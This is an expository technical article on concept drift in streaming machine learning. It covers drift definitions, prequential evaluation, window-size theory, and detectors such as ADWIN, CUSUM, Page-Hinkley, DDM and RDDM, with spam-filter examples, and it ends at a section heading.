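# Concept drift in streaming machine learning: detection, adaptation, and use in monitoring the concepts AI values depend on

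## What concept drift is and how learning from a stream works

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a machine-learning model works on. A model learns a relation between inputs and answers from past examples, so it may start to fail if that relation or the inputs change. This problem affects credit scoring, demand forecasting and the control of industrial boilers. Since the 1980s, researchers have developed methods for detecting such changes and repairing models after them. These methods might also serve a newer purpose, which is to check whether an AI system still applies categories such as harm or consent as its makers intended while both the world and the system keep changing.

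### Predict, receive the label, update

The emails a spam filter receives form a data stream, a sequence of examples that arrive over time and may come from a changing source. Each example has an input $X$ (the words in the email, the sender's address, the hour) and a label $Y$, either spam or legitimate. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes learning from a stream as a loop. At time $t$ an email $X_t$ arrives and the current model $L_t$ outputs a prediction $\hat{y}_t$. Later the true label $y_t$ arrives, perhaps because the user presses a "report spam" button, and a loss function $f(\hat{y}_t, y_t)$ scores the prediction, for example 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. The learner may then use the pair $(X_t, y_t)$ to update $L_t$ to $L_{t+1}$, or keep the old model, before the loop repeats with the next email.

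*Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) points out that, strictly speaking, there are two streams here, one of unlabelled emails waiting for a prediction and one of labelled pairs available for training. The labelled stream runs at least one step behind the other, because there would be nothing to predict if each email arrived with its label.

Ordinary "batch" learning has no such loop. Someone collects a dataset, trains a model once and deploys it, assuming that future data will resemble the training data. That assumption can fail. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), the baseline models did extremely well on held-out messages from a widely used but old collection of text-message spam, and drastically worse on recent spam. Some of that drop may reflect a different source of messages rather than the passage of time, but the old model would work worse for its users either way.

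### Real drift and virtual drift

Write $P_t(X,Y)$ for the joint distribution at time $t$, meaning the probability of every combination of email and label. This distribution is what stream researchers call the *concept*. (A category in the everyday sense, such as harm, is a *value concept* when an AI system's values depend on it.) Nobody observes $P_t$ directly, only the examples drawn from it. Concept drift has occurred between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ if

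$$P_{t_0}(X,Y) \neq P_{t_1}(X,Y).$$

The joint distribution factors as $P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is *real drift*. For example, if a user enjoys a gym's newsletter for a year, then loses interest and starts reporting it as spam, the correct label for the same email has changed. A change in $P(X)$ is *virtual drift*, which can happen with or without real drift. If the user takes a job abroad and half the incoming mail is suddenly in Portuguese, the inputs have changed, but the correct label for each message might be what it would have been before.

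Virtual drift shows in the emails themselves, but real drift may leave them looking the same, so finding it typically takes labels. The two also differ in how much damage they do, though less neatly than textbooks suggest. Only real drift moves the ideal boundary between spam and legitimate mail, but virtual drift can still cause errors because a trained model approximates that boundary only where it has seen data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained on sunny days, which may fail in snow even though snow does not change what a car is.

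Researchers use these terms loosely. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift", and Read and Žliobaitė write real drift as a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class.

That last quantity matters for spam because spammers can change it at will. Gama and colleagues mention spammers who adopt phrases such as "Facebook support" that used to mark legitimate mail. In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, and the phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 spam messages and 4 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. An email with the phrase is then spam with probability $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. After a campaign raises the spam figure to 16 per 1,000, the probability is $16/(16+4) = 0.8$. For a filter whose only input is that phrase, this is a large case of real drift, even though no user has changed their mind about any message. If the filter also read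 the forged link in each email, the campaign might have changed only $P(X)$.

Whether a drift is real or virtual depends partly on which features the learner can observe. Barboza and colleagues make the related criticism that the standard definition does not identify which part of the data-generating process changed, so they classify drifts by cause. In one of their examples, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases rises, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes even though the treatment's effect does not. A learner that cannot observe severity cannot distinguish this from a change in the treatment's effect, however much observational data it collects.

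### How drift unfolds over time

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, give each drift a start $d_s$, an end $d_e$ and a width $w = d_e - d_s$. An *abrupt* drift has width zero, as when a plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. In a *gradual* drift, the old and new concepts coexist while examples come more and more often from the new one, as when a reader is losing interest in a topic but keeps going back to it. An *incremental* drift passes continuously through intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In a *recurring* drift, an earlier concept returns, as when an old fashion becomes popular again.

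A single odd email is an outlier, not drift, and a learner that adapts to it gets worse. Many researchers classify seasonal change as recurring drift, but Read and Žliobaitė reserve the word drift for unforeseeable change, so they count hotter weather every summer as part of the concept.

### Drift as dependence on time

Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, proposed another definition and proved it equivalent to the usual one under mild technical conditions. Attach a timestamp to every example and treat the time $T$ as a random variable too: first draw a moment from the distribution of arrival times, then draw an example from the distribution in force at that moment. Drift exists exactly when $X$ and $T$ are statistically dependent, that is, when some stretch of time $W$ and some set of examples $A$ satisfy

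$$P(T \in W,\; X \in A) \neq P(T \in W)\,P(X \in A).$$

$X$ can stand for the email alone or for the email with its label. If the distribution is the same at every moment, a timestamp carries no information about the email. If the distribution changes, some kind of email makes up a larger share of the mail in some periods than in others. Suppose 10% of a year's mail arrives in March and 2% of the year's mail mentions Facebook support. Without drift, 0.2% of the year's mail should both arrive in March and mention Facebook support. If 1% does, then half of the messages that mention Facebook support arrive in March, and the distribution has drifted.

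Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) explain in *One or two things we know about concept drift* that, under the older definition, drift is a property of the particular sample. One sample may contain drift while another, taken from the same process over the same period at a different sampling frequency, does not. If the model includes a distribution over time, drift becomes a property of the process instead.

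The equivalence also turns drift detection into a test of independence, a problem for which statisticians already have good tools. Most detectors compare two windows, meaning two sets of past examples, which requires choosing where to cut the stream. Hinder and colleagues describe a quantity whose average follows a sine wave over time. If each window spans a whole number of cycles, both contain the same mixture of values and the comparison finds no difference. The values still depend on the timestamp, so a test of independence can find the drift. A detector that tries many cuts would also find it, but with more computation.

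Under this definition, real drift means that $Y$ depends on $T$ given $X$. For email, this means that the date still helps to predict the label even when the full email is known. Because the definition treats drift as a relation between data and time, one can also train a model to predict the date from the email and inspect which features it relies on. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) describes this use in explaining drift as an advantage of the definition.

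The theory assumes that examples are independent of each other given their times. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) discusses how hard it is to define drift without that assumption. Ballots fit the assumption well. The temperature of one object fits it poorly, because each moment has a single value and a run of warm readings may occur only because each reading tends to be close to the one before it. Email falls in between, since replies and spam campaigns arrive in bunches.

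### Scoring the model and scoring the alarm

Stream researchers test models with *prequential evaluation*, also known as test-then-train, because cross-validation, the usual method, shuffles training and test data together and loses their order in time. Each new email is used first to test the model and then to train it, so the model is always tested on messages it has not seen, and no data has to be held out from training. The running total of losses over $n$ emails is $S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f(\hat{y}_t, y_t)$, where $f$ is the loss function, $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's prediction and $y_t$ is the true label.

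Accuracy averaged over the whole stream falls slowly when a model starts to fail. A filter that is right on 95% of its first 9,000 emails and 60% of the next 1,000 still has an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, therefore argue for prequential error with forgetting, which counts only a recent window or gives older results less weight. High accuracy can also mislead when neighbouring labels tend to agree, because any method that stays close to the recent past then scores higher. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, tested a rule that repeats the last label on a well-known stream of electricity data with this property. The rule scored 84.8%, against 76.3% for naive Bayes, a standard simple classifier.

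A *drift detector* monitors the stream and raises an alarm when it finds evidence that the distribution has changed. Many detectors do this by tracking the model's error rate. A detector needs its own scores, separate from the model's. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the number of examples between a change and its alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues also set a deadline for detection. If an abrupt drift happens at email 10,000 and the deadline is 500 emails, an alarm at 10,200 is correct with a delay of 200, an alarm at 7,000 is false, and the drift counts as missed if there is no alarm between 10,000 and 10,500. They average the delay over only the drifts a detector catches, so a detector that catches only obvious drifts can appear fast. The average therefore has to be read alongside the share of drifts caught.

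A detector that waits for more data raises fewer false alarms but reports drift later. The right balance depends on the application, since a false alarm may lead the system to discard a good filter, while a late alarm leaves a bad one running. Measuring either error requires knowing when drift happened, which almost nobody knows for real streams. Gower-Winter and colleagues add that better predictions after an alarm do not prove the alarm was right, because retraining on fresh data often helps even when there was no drift.

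### Active and passive methods

*Active* methods adapt the model only after a detector raises an alarm, for example by rebuilding the filter. *Passive* methods adapt it continually without checking whether anything has changed, for example by retraining the filter every night on the latest 5,000 emails. Gama and colleagues call active methods informed and passive methods blind.

A passive method has no drift detector, so it cannot fail because a detector missed a change. But it forgets at a constant rate, so it discards useful examples in quiet periods and keeps stale ones just after a sudden change. An active method can keep a long memory while things are stable and drop it quickly when they change, provided the detector works. If the drift is too slow to trigger the detector, the model stays stale. Alippi, Qi and Roveri (2017), in *Learning in nonstationary environments*, regard the two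 families as complementary. They argue that the choice depends on how fast the environment changes and how much computation is available, and they propose a hybrid.

### Where the field came from

In *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) considered how a learner can tell whether a failed prediction is noise or a sign that the concept has begun to drift. They used weather as an example. Low air pressure sometimes precedes rain and sometimes doesn't, and after a volcanic eruption, reliable signs may become unreliable for months. They had their program STAGGER learn a category of simple objects and changed its definition twice, ending with "blue or green". Accuracy fell at each change and then recovered. Recovery was considerably slower when STAGGER had more than four times as much training before each change, which they compared to animal learning.

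*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) traces drift to circumstances the learner cannot see. For example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs relied only on a window of recent examples, shrank it when drift seemed likely, and in one version stored old descriptions in case an earlier context returned. The paper also cites a theoretical result that no learner can track a concept that may flip at random after every example, so all drift handling relies on some stability between changes.

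The survey by Gama and colleagues, published in its final form in 2014, brought together scattered work on concept drift and divided an adaptive system into memory, change detection, learning and loss estimation.

### What the standard setting assumes

Labels come from outside the learner, usually soon after the prediction. In Widmer and Kubat's setting, the correct answer follows each prediction immediately. In practice, labels are often late or missing. A lender that predicts bankruptcy within a year waits a year for its label, and a user who never opens the junk folder supplies no label for a good message wrongly sent there. Gama and colleagues note the dilemma that where true labels are easy to get, there is little need for a model to predict them.

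Stream learning also assumes that the labels are correct. Methods since STAGGER tolerate some noise, but only scattered errors around a fixed standard. If the people who report spam grow careless, or adopt a different idea of spam, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and the learner adapts to it. Nothing in the stream shows whether the change is an error or a legitimate revision. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) treats the easier case in which someone openly revises the rule that defines the label, so the learner can use the revision itself instead of inferring it from later data.

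Finally, the model changes only when the update step changes it, so if a fixed filter starts making more mistakes, the emails or their labels must have changed. That inference fails if the model can change for other reasons, such as when a developer replaces a language model without changing its name.

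## How much of the past to keep: windows and forgetting

A spam filter that retrains every night needs a rule for which old emails to train on. Suppose it estimates how often emails containing the phrase "Facebook support" are spam. An estimate from the last 20 such emails is up to date but can easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance. Using the last 2,000 reduces the chance error to about one point, but the estimate may be out of date. For example, if the true rate jumped from 20% to 80% when a spam campaign began 500 such emails ago, the average over all 2,000 would be 35%, and the filter would still treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail.

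### Fixed windows and fading weights

The simplest memory is a sliding window of fixed length, which drops the oldest examples as new ones arrive. Gama and colleagues note that researchers often use it as a baseline. The length can be a number of examples or a period of time. If it is a period of time, such as one week, the window holds little data when few examples arrived in that period.

A window gives each example full weight until it drops out. Gradual forgetting instead gives an example that arrived $j$ steps ago the weight $e^{-\lambda j}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means faster forgetting and $\lambda = 0$ means none. The learner can keep a running average this way without storing any examples. At each step, it multiplies the old total and the old count by a fading factor $\alpha = e^{-\lambda}$, then adds the new value to the total and 1 to the count.

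With $\lambda = 0.001$, an email loses half its weight after 693 more have arrived. The faded average then has about the same random error as a plain average over a window of the last 2,000 emails, and its data are equally old on average. But the two respond differently to an abrupt change. A thousand emails after the change, old data make up 50% of the window but only 37% of the faded average. After 2,000 emails, the window contains no old data, while the faded average still gives them 14% of its weight.

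### The best window when the drift rate is known

Both methods need a number set in advance, $n$ or $\lambda$. Learning theory shows how the right choice depends on the speed of drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) splits the error of a model trained on the last $n$ examples into two parts. Statistical error comes from having a finite sample and is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Drift error comes from using old examples and is at most about $n\Delta$.

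Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is: the largest number of points that its possible rules can label in every combination. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, $d = 3$. The drift rate $\Delta$ is the most that the probability of any event can change from one example to the next. Dropping constants, the error beyond that of the best available rule is

$$E(n) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + n\Delta.$$

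Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2n^{3/2}} + \Delta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* = \left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$, the best window is about 2,900 examples.

| Window length | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
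| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

Since the formula omits constants, these figures are useful mainly for comparison. The total is fairly flat near its minimum, so a window three times too long or too short does limited harm. The minimum error is proportional to $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, so when drift slows and $\Delta$ falls by a factor of ten, the error falls only by a factor of 2.2, while the best window grows 4.6 times. Mazzetto and Upfal credit Philip Long with proving in 1998 that a learner can achieve this error rate, and they note that no method can improve on it in general.

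### Cleaner labels allow faster drift

The theory began with an easier problem. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) adapted the story of Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke to a changed world. In their version, he wakes at intervals, answers one yes-or-no question about the current state of the world, hears the correct answer and goes back to sleep. They asked how long he can sleep each time and still answer well.

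Helmbold and Long studied a model in which the inputs always come from the same distribution and some rule in the learner's class labels every example perfectly. That rule may change between examples, but each version disagrees with the next on at most a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs. The learner takes a fixed number of recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Helmbold and Long proved that this keeps the chance of a mistake below $\varepsilon$ as long as $\Delta$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2/(d \ln(1/\varepsilon))$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. For linear boundaries and axis-aligned boxes, they also proved that no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times $\varepsilon^2/d$, even with unlimited computing power.

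The result also implies that the achievable error is about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$. With perfect labels, statistical error falls like $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, because a single contradicting example can rule out a wrong candidate. Minimizing $d/n + n\Delta$ gives $n = \sqrt{d/\Delta}$. For the numbers used above, that is a window of 1,000 and an error of about 0.02 instead of 0.088. A learner with clean labels can therefore use a shorter window and follow the same drift more closely.

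In 1992, Peter Bartlett introduced a more general setting in which the whole joint distribution can drift. It covers noisy labels and changing inputs, and leads to the cube-root rate. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) treats a case in between, where the inputs and the target rule both drift slowly. It gives an algorithm whose error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

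### FLORA's growing and shrinking window

All these window lengths depend on $\Delta$, which a learner almost never knows, and a wrong guess can increase the error. If a designer assumes $\Delta = 0.00001$ and the true rate is ten times higher, the window of 2,900 gives an error of about 0.35, compared with 0.19 for the best window. The rate may also vary, in which case no single length stays right for long.

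Widmer and Kubat dealt with this by letting the learner's own performance set the window. Their program FLORA2 describes a category by rules such as "green or circular" and checks two signs after every example. One is its recent accuracy. The other is coverage, the number of positive examples that the rules match divided by the number of conditions in them. Two conditions that together match 17 positive examples have a coverage of 8.5. Low coverage means that the program needs many special-case rules to fit its window, as it would if the window mixed two concepts. FLORA2 then acts as follows:

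- If coverage is below 1.2, or accuracy is below 70% and falling, it suspects drift and drops the oldest 20% of the window.
- If coverage is above 8 and accuracy above 70%, it shrinks the window by one example to save memory.
- If coverage is between 4 and 8 and accuracy above 70%, it keeps the length fixed.
- Otherwise it lets the window grow by one.

Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA2 on the three block-world categories from the STAGGER experiments, switching the target category after every 40 examples. After a switch, the window grew a little, then shrank, and accuracy soon approached 100% again. In another test, they spread each change over 50, 100 or 200 examples. The slower the change, the less sharply the window shrank, though accuracy usually recovered soon after the transition ended.

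This heuristic assumes stable periods separated by changes of any size, whereas Helmbold and Long's theory assumes constant, slight drift. It has no guarantee, and its thresholds depend on the language used for the program's rules. Widmer and Kubat thought it hopeless to try to make the heuristic fully general.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, replaced hand-set thresholds with a statistical test. Their algorithm, ADWIN, monitors a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a filter's 0-or-1 losses. It works like this:

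1. Add the newest value to the window, which now holds $n$ values.
2. Try every way of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$.
3. For each split, compare the difference between the two means with the threshold

$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4}{\delta'}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{n}.$$

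4. If any difference exceeds its threshold, drop values from the old end and check again, until no split does.

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its true mean. $m$ acts as a sample size for the comparison and depends mostly on the smaller part. With $n_0 = 1{,}000$ and $n_1 = 10$, for example, $m$ is just under 10. The user chooses the confidence parameter $\delta$, and ADWIN divides it by $n$ because each split is another chance of a false alarm.

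With $\delta = 0.002$, two halves of 100 values give $m = 50$ and $\delta' = 0.00001$, so their means must differ by about 0.36. Two halves of 1,000 give $m = 500$ and $\delta' = 0.000001$, and a difference of about 0.12 is enough. If a filter has had a 5% error rate for 1,000 emails and the rate jumps to 40%, the difference in means between the emails before and after the change will typically cross the threshold after about 63 more emails. But if the rate rises only to 10%, ADWIN may never detect the change, because the difference is about 0.05 and, with 1,000 emails before the change, the threshold at that split never falls below about 0.096, however many emails follow.

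Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees for ADWIN. If the true mean has been constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN cuts the window at a given step is at most $\delta$. If the window can be split into two parts whose true means differ by more than $2\varepsilon_{cut}$, ADWIN cuts it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The false-alarm limit applies to each step, so false alarms can accumulate over a long stream. Both guarantees also assume that the values are independent, but errors on a burst of near-identical spam are not.

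In practice, users mostly run ADWIN with another threshold that takes account of the variance $\sigma^2$ of the values in the window:

$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2 \ln\frac{2}{\delta'}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}.$$

When a filter rarely errs, its error stream has low variance, so a smaller difference is good evidence of change. With an overall error rate of 5% and two halves of 1,000 results each, this threshold is about 0.07 instead of 0.12. If the filter errs half the time, the variance is at its maximum and the simpler formula gives a slightly lower threshold. Menelaus, a software library for drift detection, uses $\delta = 0.002$ by default and leaves the more conservative bound off, according to its documentation.

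Storing every value and testing every split would be slow, so the practical version, ADWIN2, groups values into buckets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps only summary statistics for each bucket. When there are too many buckets of one size, it merges the two oldest into one of the next size. With Menelaus's default of at most five buckets per size, 90 buckets are enough for a window of a million values. ADWIN2 tests splits only at the borders between buckets, and older buckets are larger, so it locates old changes less precisely than recent ones.

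The algorithm also adapts to steady drift, up to a point. If the mean rises by $\Delta$ at each step, the means of the two halves of a window of length $n$ differ by $n\Delta/2$, and ADWIN should start cutting when this exceeds the threshold. The window length at which this happens grows like $\Delta^{-2/3}$, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, which is the same power as in the formula for the best window. For $\Delta = 0.00001$ and the simpler threshold, it is roughly 11,000 values. The window's mean would by then be about 0.055 below the current mean, so the threshold that limits false alarms also makes ADWIN's window rather long when drift is slow.

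ADWIN estimates where the change happened, so it also indicates which examples a model should retrain on. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a general scheme in which a learner retrains after an alarm on a buffer of recent examples. If the buffer holds 1,000 examples and the alarm comes 200 examples after an abrupt change, 800 of the buffered examples belong to the old concept. Some ensembles, which combine several models, run a copy of ADWIN for each member.

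### Choosing a window for a whole class of models

ADWIN tracks one number, and if that number is a model's overall error rate, it can stay level while the data change. The model might make more mistakes on invoices and fewer on newsletters, even though a model trained only on recent mail would do better on both. Theorists have looked for ways to choose a training window that is nearly right for every rule the learner might adopt.

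*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a method for choosing the window when labels are perfect. The method looks for the longest recent window on which some rule in the class makes no more than roughly $d$ mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. It applies the same limit to every shorter recent stretch, so a rule cannot offset poor recent results with good older ones. If the target were fixed, at least one rule would make no mistakes, so a growing number of mistakes by even the best rule shows that the target has moved. The method needs no information about the drift rate, which can vary arbitrarily, yet its error bound nearly matches that of a learner given the rate at every step.

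Noisy labels break this argument, since even the right rule then keeps making apparent mistakes. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm handles noisy labels without estimating the drift, which is often impossible to estimate directly because the learner gets only one example from each moment's distribution. The algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it computes every rule's error rate on the last $n$ examples and on the last $2n$, and finds the largest difference for any rule. If this difference is small compared with the statistical error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the longer window is safe and the doubling continues. A large difference means substantial drift must have occurred within the last $2n$ examples, so the algorithm stops at $n$.

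They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window chosen with full knowledge of the drift. If there was no drift, the algorithm does almost as well as one that uses the whole history. The guarantee depends on how far past distributions are from the present one, not on the sum of the steps between them, so a distribution that fluctuates around one point does not count as having drifted far. Two practical obstacles are that the constants in the proof are large and that finding the largest difference over all rules can be computationally hard.

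*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) adapts the idea to estimating the frequencies of discrete items, such as words. Earlier adaptive methods needed a fixed, finite list of possible items. The new algorithm computes its bounds from the data, so the list can change over time or even be infinite, as it might for a filter that keeps receiving new words.

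### Keeping old examples that still hold

All the windows described so far use age as a proxy for relevance. Gama and colleagues point out that this fails when data are noisy or old concepts return. Gower-Winter and colleagues raise a separate difficulty, which is that the drift a method detects depends partly on its window.

FLORA3, the version of Widmer and Kubat's program that stores old sets of rules, saves its current set whenever it seems stable. When it next detects possible drift, it looks for a saved set that fits the current window, updates that set on the window's examples and adopts it if it is more concise than the current rules. On a repeating cycle of three concepts, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2 when a concept returned. It did worse when the third concept first appeared, because it sometimes reused an old set by mistake. It also usually stored four to seven sets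 of rules for only three concepts.

Other methods keep the examples themselves. Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows*, describe a method that keeps some older examples alongside the newest ones. They tested it with "lazy" learners, which store examples and do most of their computation when making a prediction. The best known is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new email by a vote among the $k$ most similar stored emails. Forgetting is easy for such a classifier because deleting an example removes its influence at once.

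*KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift* (Losing, Hammer and Wersing) uses this property to choose which examples to keep by consistency as well as age. Its method, SAM-kNN, has a short-term memory for the current concept and a long-term memory for information from earlier concepts that is still valid. The short-term memory is a window of recent examples. At each step, the method compares the whole window with its latest half, quarter and so on, down to 50 examples. It keeps the version with the lowest test-then-train error, so it needs no drift detector.

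Examples that leave the short-term memory pass into the long-term memory unless recent ones contradict them. To check for contradictions with a recent email, the method finds that email's five nearest neighbours in the short-term memory and measures the distance to the farthest one with the same label. It then finds the email's five nearest neighbours among the older examples and deletes any that lie within that distance but have a different label. The method runs this check on the long-term memory each time a new email arrives, and compresses the long-term memory when the two memories together reach 5,000 examples. For each prediction, it uses the short-term memory, the long-term memory or both combined, whichever has been most accurate on the current concept. Losing and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments, on artificial and real streams with several kinds of drift,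 and reported competitive accuracy throughout.

SAM-kNN is well suited to virtual drift. If a user works abroad for a year and receives mostly Portuguese mail, nothing in that mail contradicts the stored English examples, so they are still available when the user comes home. The method handles real drift that later reverses less well. If the user starts reporting a gym's newsletter as spam, it deletes the nearby examples labelled legitimate and has to relearn them if the user's interest returns. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (2026) argues more broadly that such cleaning may permanently discard useful examples when the evidence of change is still uncertain. FLORA3 avoids this loss by saving the whole of the old description, but it then has to detect when that description applies again.

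## Detecting drift from a model's errors

When the correct labels for a spam filter's predictions arrive, each prediction can be recorded as a 0 if it was right or a 1 if it was wrong. As long as the emails come from the same distribution, the filter's error rate should fall or level off as it learns from more examples, so a clear rise suggests that the distribution has changed. Detectors that monitor this stream of 0s and 1s work with any kind of model, and they are the largest group of drift detectors, according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022).

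Error rates also rise by chance, so many drift detectors use statistical process control, a method long used in factories, to decide when a rise is large enough to treat as drift. For example, a machine that fills flour bags never puts exactly the same weight in each, so inspectors work out how much variation is normal and stop the machine only when the weights go outside those limits. Drift detectors set similar limits on a model's error rate.

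### CUSUM and the Page-Hinkley test

Ewan Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in a 1954 paper on continuous inspection. Pesaranghader (2018) gives the form that stream researchers use. Let $x_t$ be the filter's loss on email $t$, and start from $g_0 = 0$. After each email, compute

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - \delta)$$

and raise an alarm when $g_t > \lambda$. The allowance $\delta$ sets how high an error rate the user will tolerate, and the threshold $\lambda$ sets how much evidence an alarm requires.

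Suppose the filter normally misclassifies 10% of emails, and the user sets $\delta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10$. Each mistake adds 0.8 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.2, so at the normal error rate the sum falls by 0.1 per email on average and stays near zero. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the sum rises by 0.1 per email on average and reaches the threshold after about 100 emails. Setting $\lambda = 5$ would halve the delay but cause more false alarms.

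CUSUM needs a sensible $\delta$, which requires knowing the normal error rate. The Page-Hinkley test, a variant, estimates that rate from the stream. It adds up how far each loss exceeds the running mean $\bar{x}_t$, less an allowance, and keeps the lowest value the sum has reached:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta), \qquad M_t = \min(m_1, \dots, m_t).$$

The test raises an alarm when $m_t - M_t > \lambda$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 10$, the jump in error rate from 10% to 30% triggers an alarm after about 70 emails, whether the filter had been stable for 1,000 emails or 10,000.

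### DDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, sets its limits from the data. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), and it remains a standard baseline. After $i$ emails, let $p_i$ be the share the filter got wrong. If each mistake is an independent event with a fixed probability, the standard deviation of that share is about

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

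DDM then works as follows:

1. After each email, update $p_i$ and $s_i$.
2. If $p_i + s_i$ is the lowest value so far, store the pair as $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$.
3. If $p_i + s_i \geq p_{min} + 2s_{min}$, issue a warning and start saving emails.
4. If $p_i + s_i \geq p_{min} + 3s_{min}$, raise an alarm, train a new model on the emails saved since the warning, and reset the statistics.

If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model. Because $s_i$ is also on the left-hand side, the error rate has to rise by only about one standard deviation to trigger a warning and two to trigger an alarm.

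Suppose again that the filter's error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. The table shows when DDM reacts if errors arrive exactly at their expected rate. In a real stream, the delays would vary around these figures.

| Stable emails before the jump | $s_{min}$ | Emails until warning | Emails until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 49 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 152 | 308 |
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 476 | 957 |

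DDM takes longer to detect a jump of the same size after a longer stable period, because $p_i$ averages over everything since the last reset. If $n$ emails arrived before the jump and $k$ have arrived since, the average has risen by $0.2k/(n+k)$, or roughly $0.2k/n$. An alarm needs a rise of about $2s_{min}$, which is $0.6/\sqrt{n}$. Setting the two equal gives $k \approx 3\sqrt{n}$. A longer history reduces the rise needed for an alarm, but it dilutes new errors even more.

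Slow changes are even harder to detect. If the error rate stays at 10% for 10,000 emails and then climbs steadily to 30% over the next 5,000, DDM raises its alarm about 1,900 emails into the climb, when the error rate is already near 18%.

DDM also has trouble with very accurate models. Implementations commonly wait for 30 examples before they start testing. A filter with a 1% error rate has a 74% chance of making no mistakes on those examples. If it makes none, both stored values are zero, and DDM raises an alarm no later than the next mistake.

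Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams. In one, where all the labels flip halfway through, DDM cut a decision tree's final error from 49% to 8%. It made little difference to a perceptron, a simple linear model. However, each concept in these streams lasted only 1,000 examples, too short for the growing delay to matter much. They also tested DDM on predicting one day of electricity price movements. A tree trained on all the past data had an error of 18.7%, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the data DDM selected. In hindsight, the best of 134 training periods they tried also gave 10.4%. DDM raised no alarms on census data collected at a single point in time.

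### RDDM limits the history

The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) uses the same rule as DDM but discards old results. When a stable period reaches 40,000 examples, the default maximum in the CapyMOA library, RDDM recalculates its statistics from the latest 7,000 without changing the model. It also turns a warning into an alarm if the warning lasts for 1,400 examples. Its default limits are 1.773 standard deviations for a warning and 2.258 for an alarm, both lower than DDM's.

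If the same jump came after 40,000 stable emails, DDM would take about 610 emails to raise an alarm. RDDM would take about 380 if the jump came just before it shortened its history, and about 160 if the jump came just after. RDDM's lower limits account for part of that gain but also make false alarms more likely. Khan and Sadaoui report that RDDM detects more drifts than DDM and finds them earlier, particularly when they are gradual, but that it may need careful tuning.

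### Other ways to read the error stream

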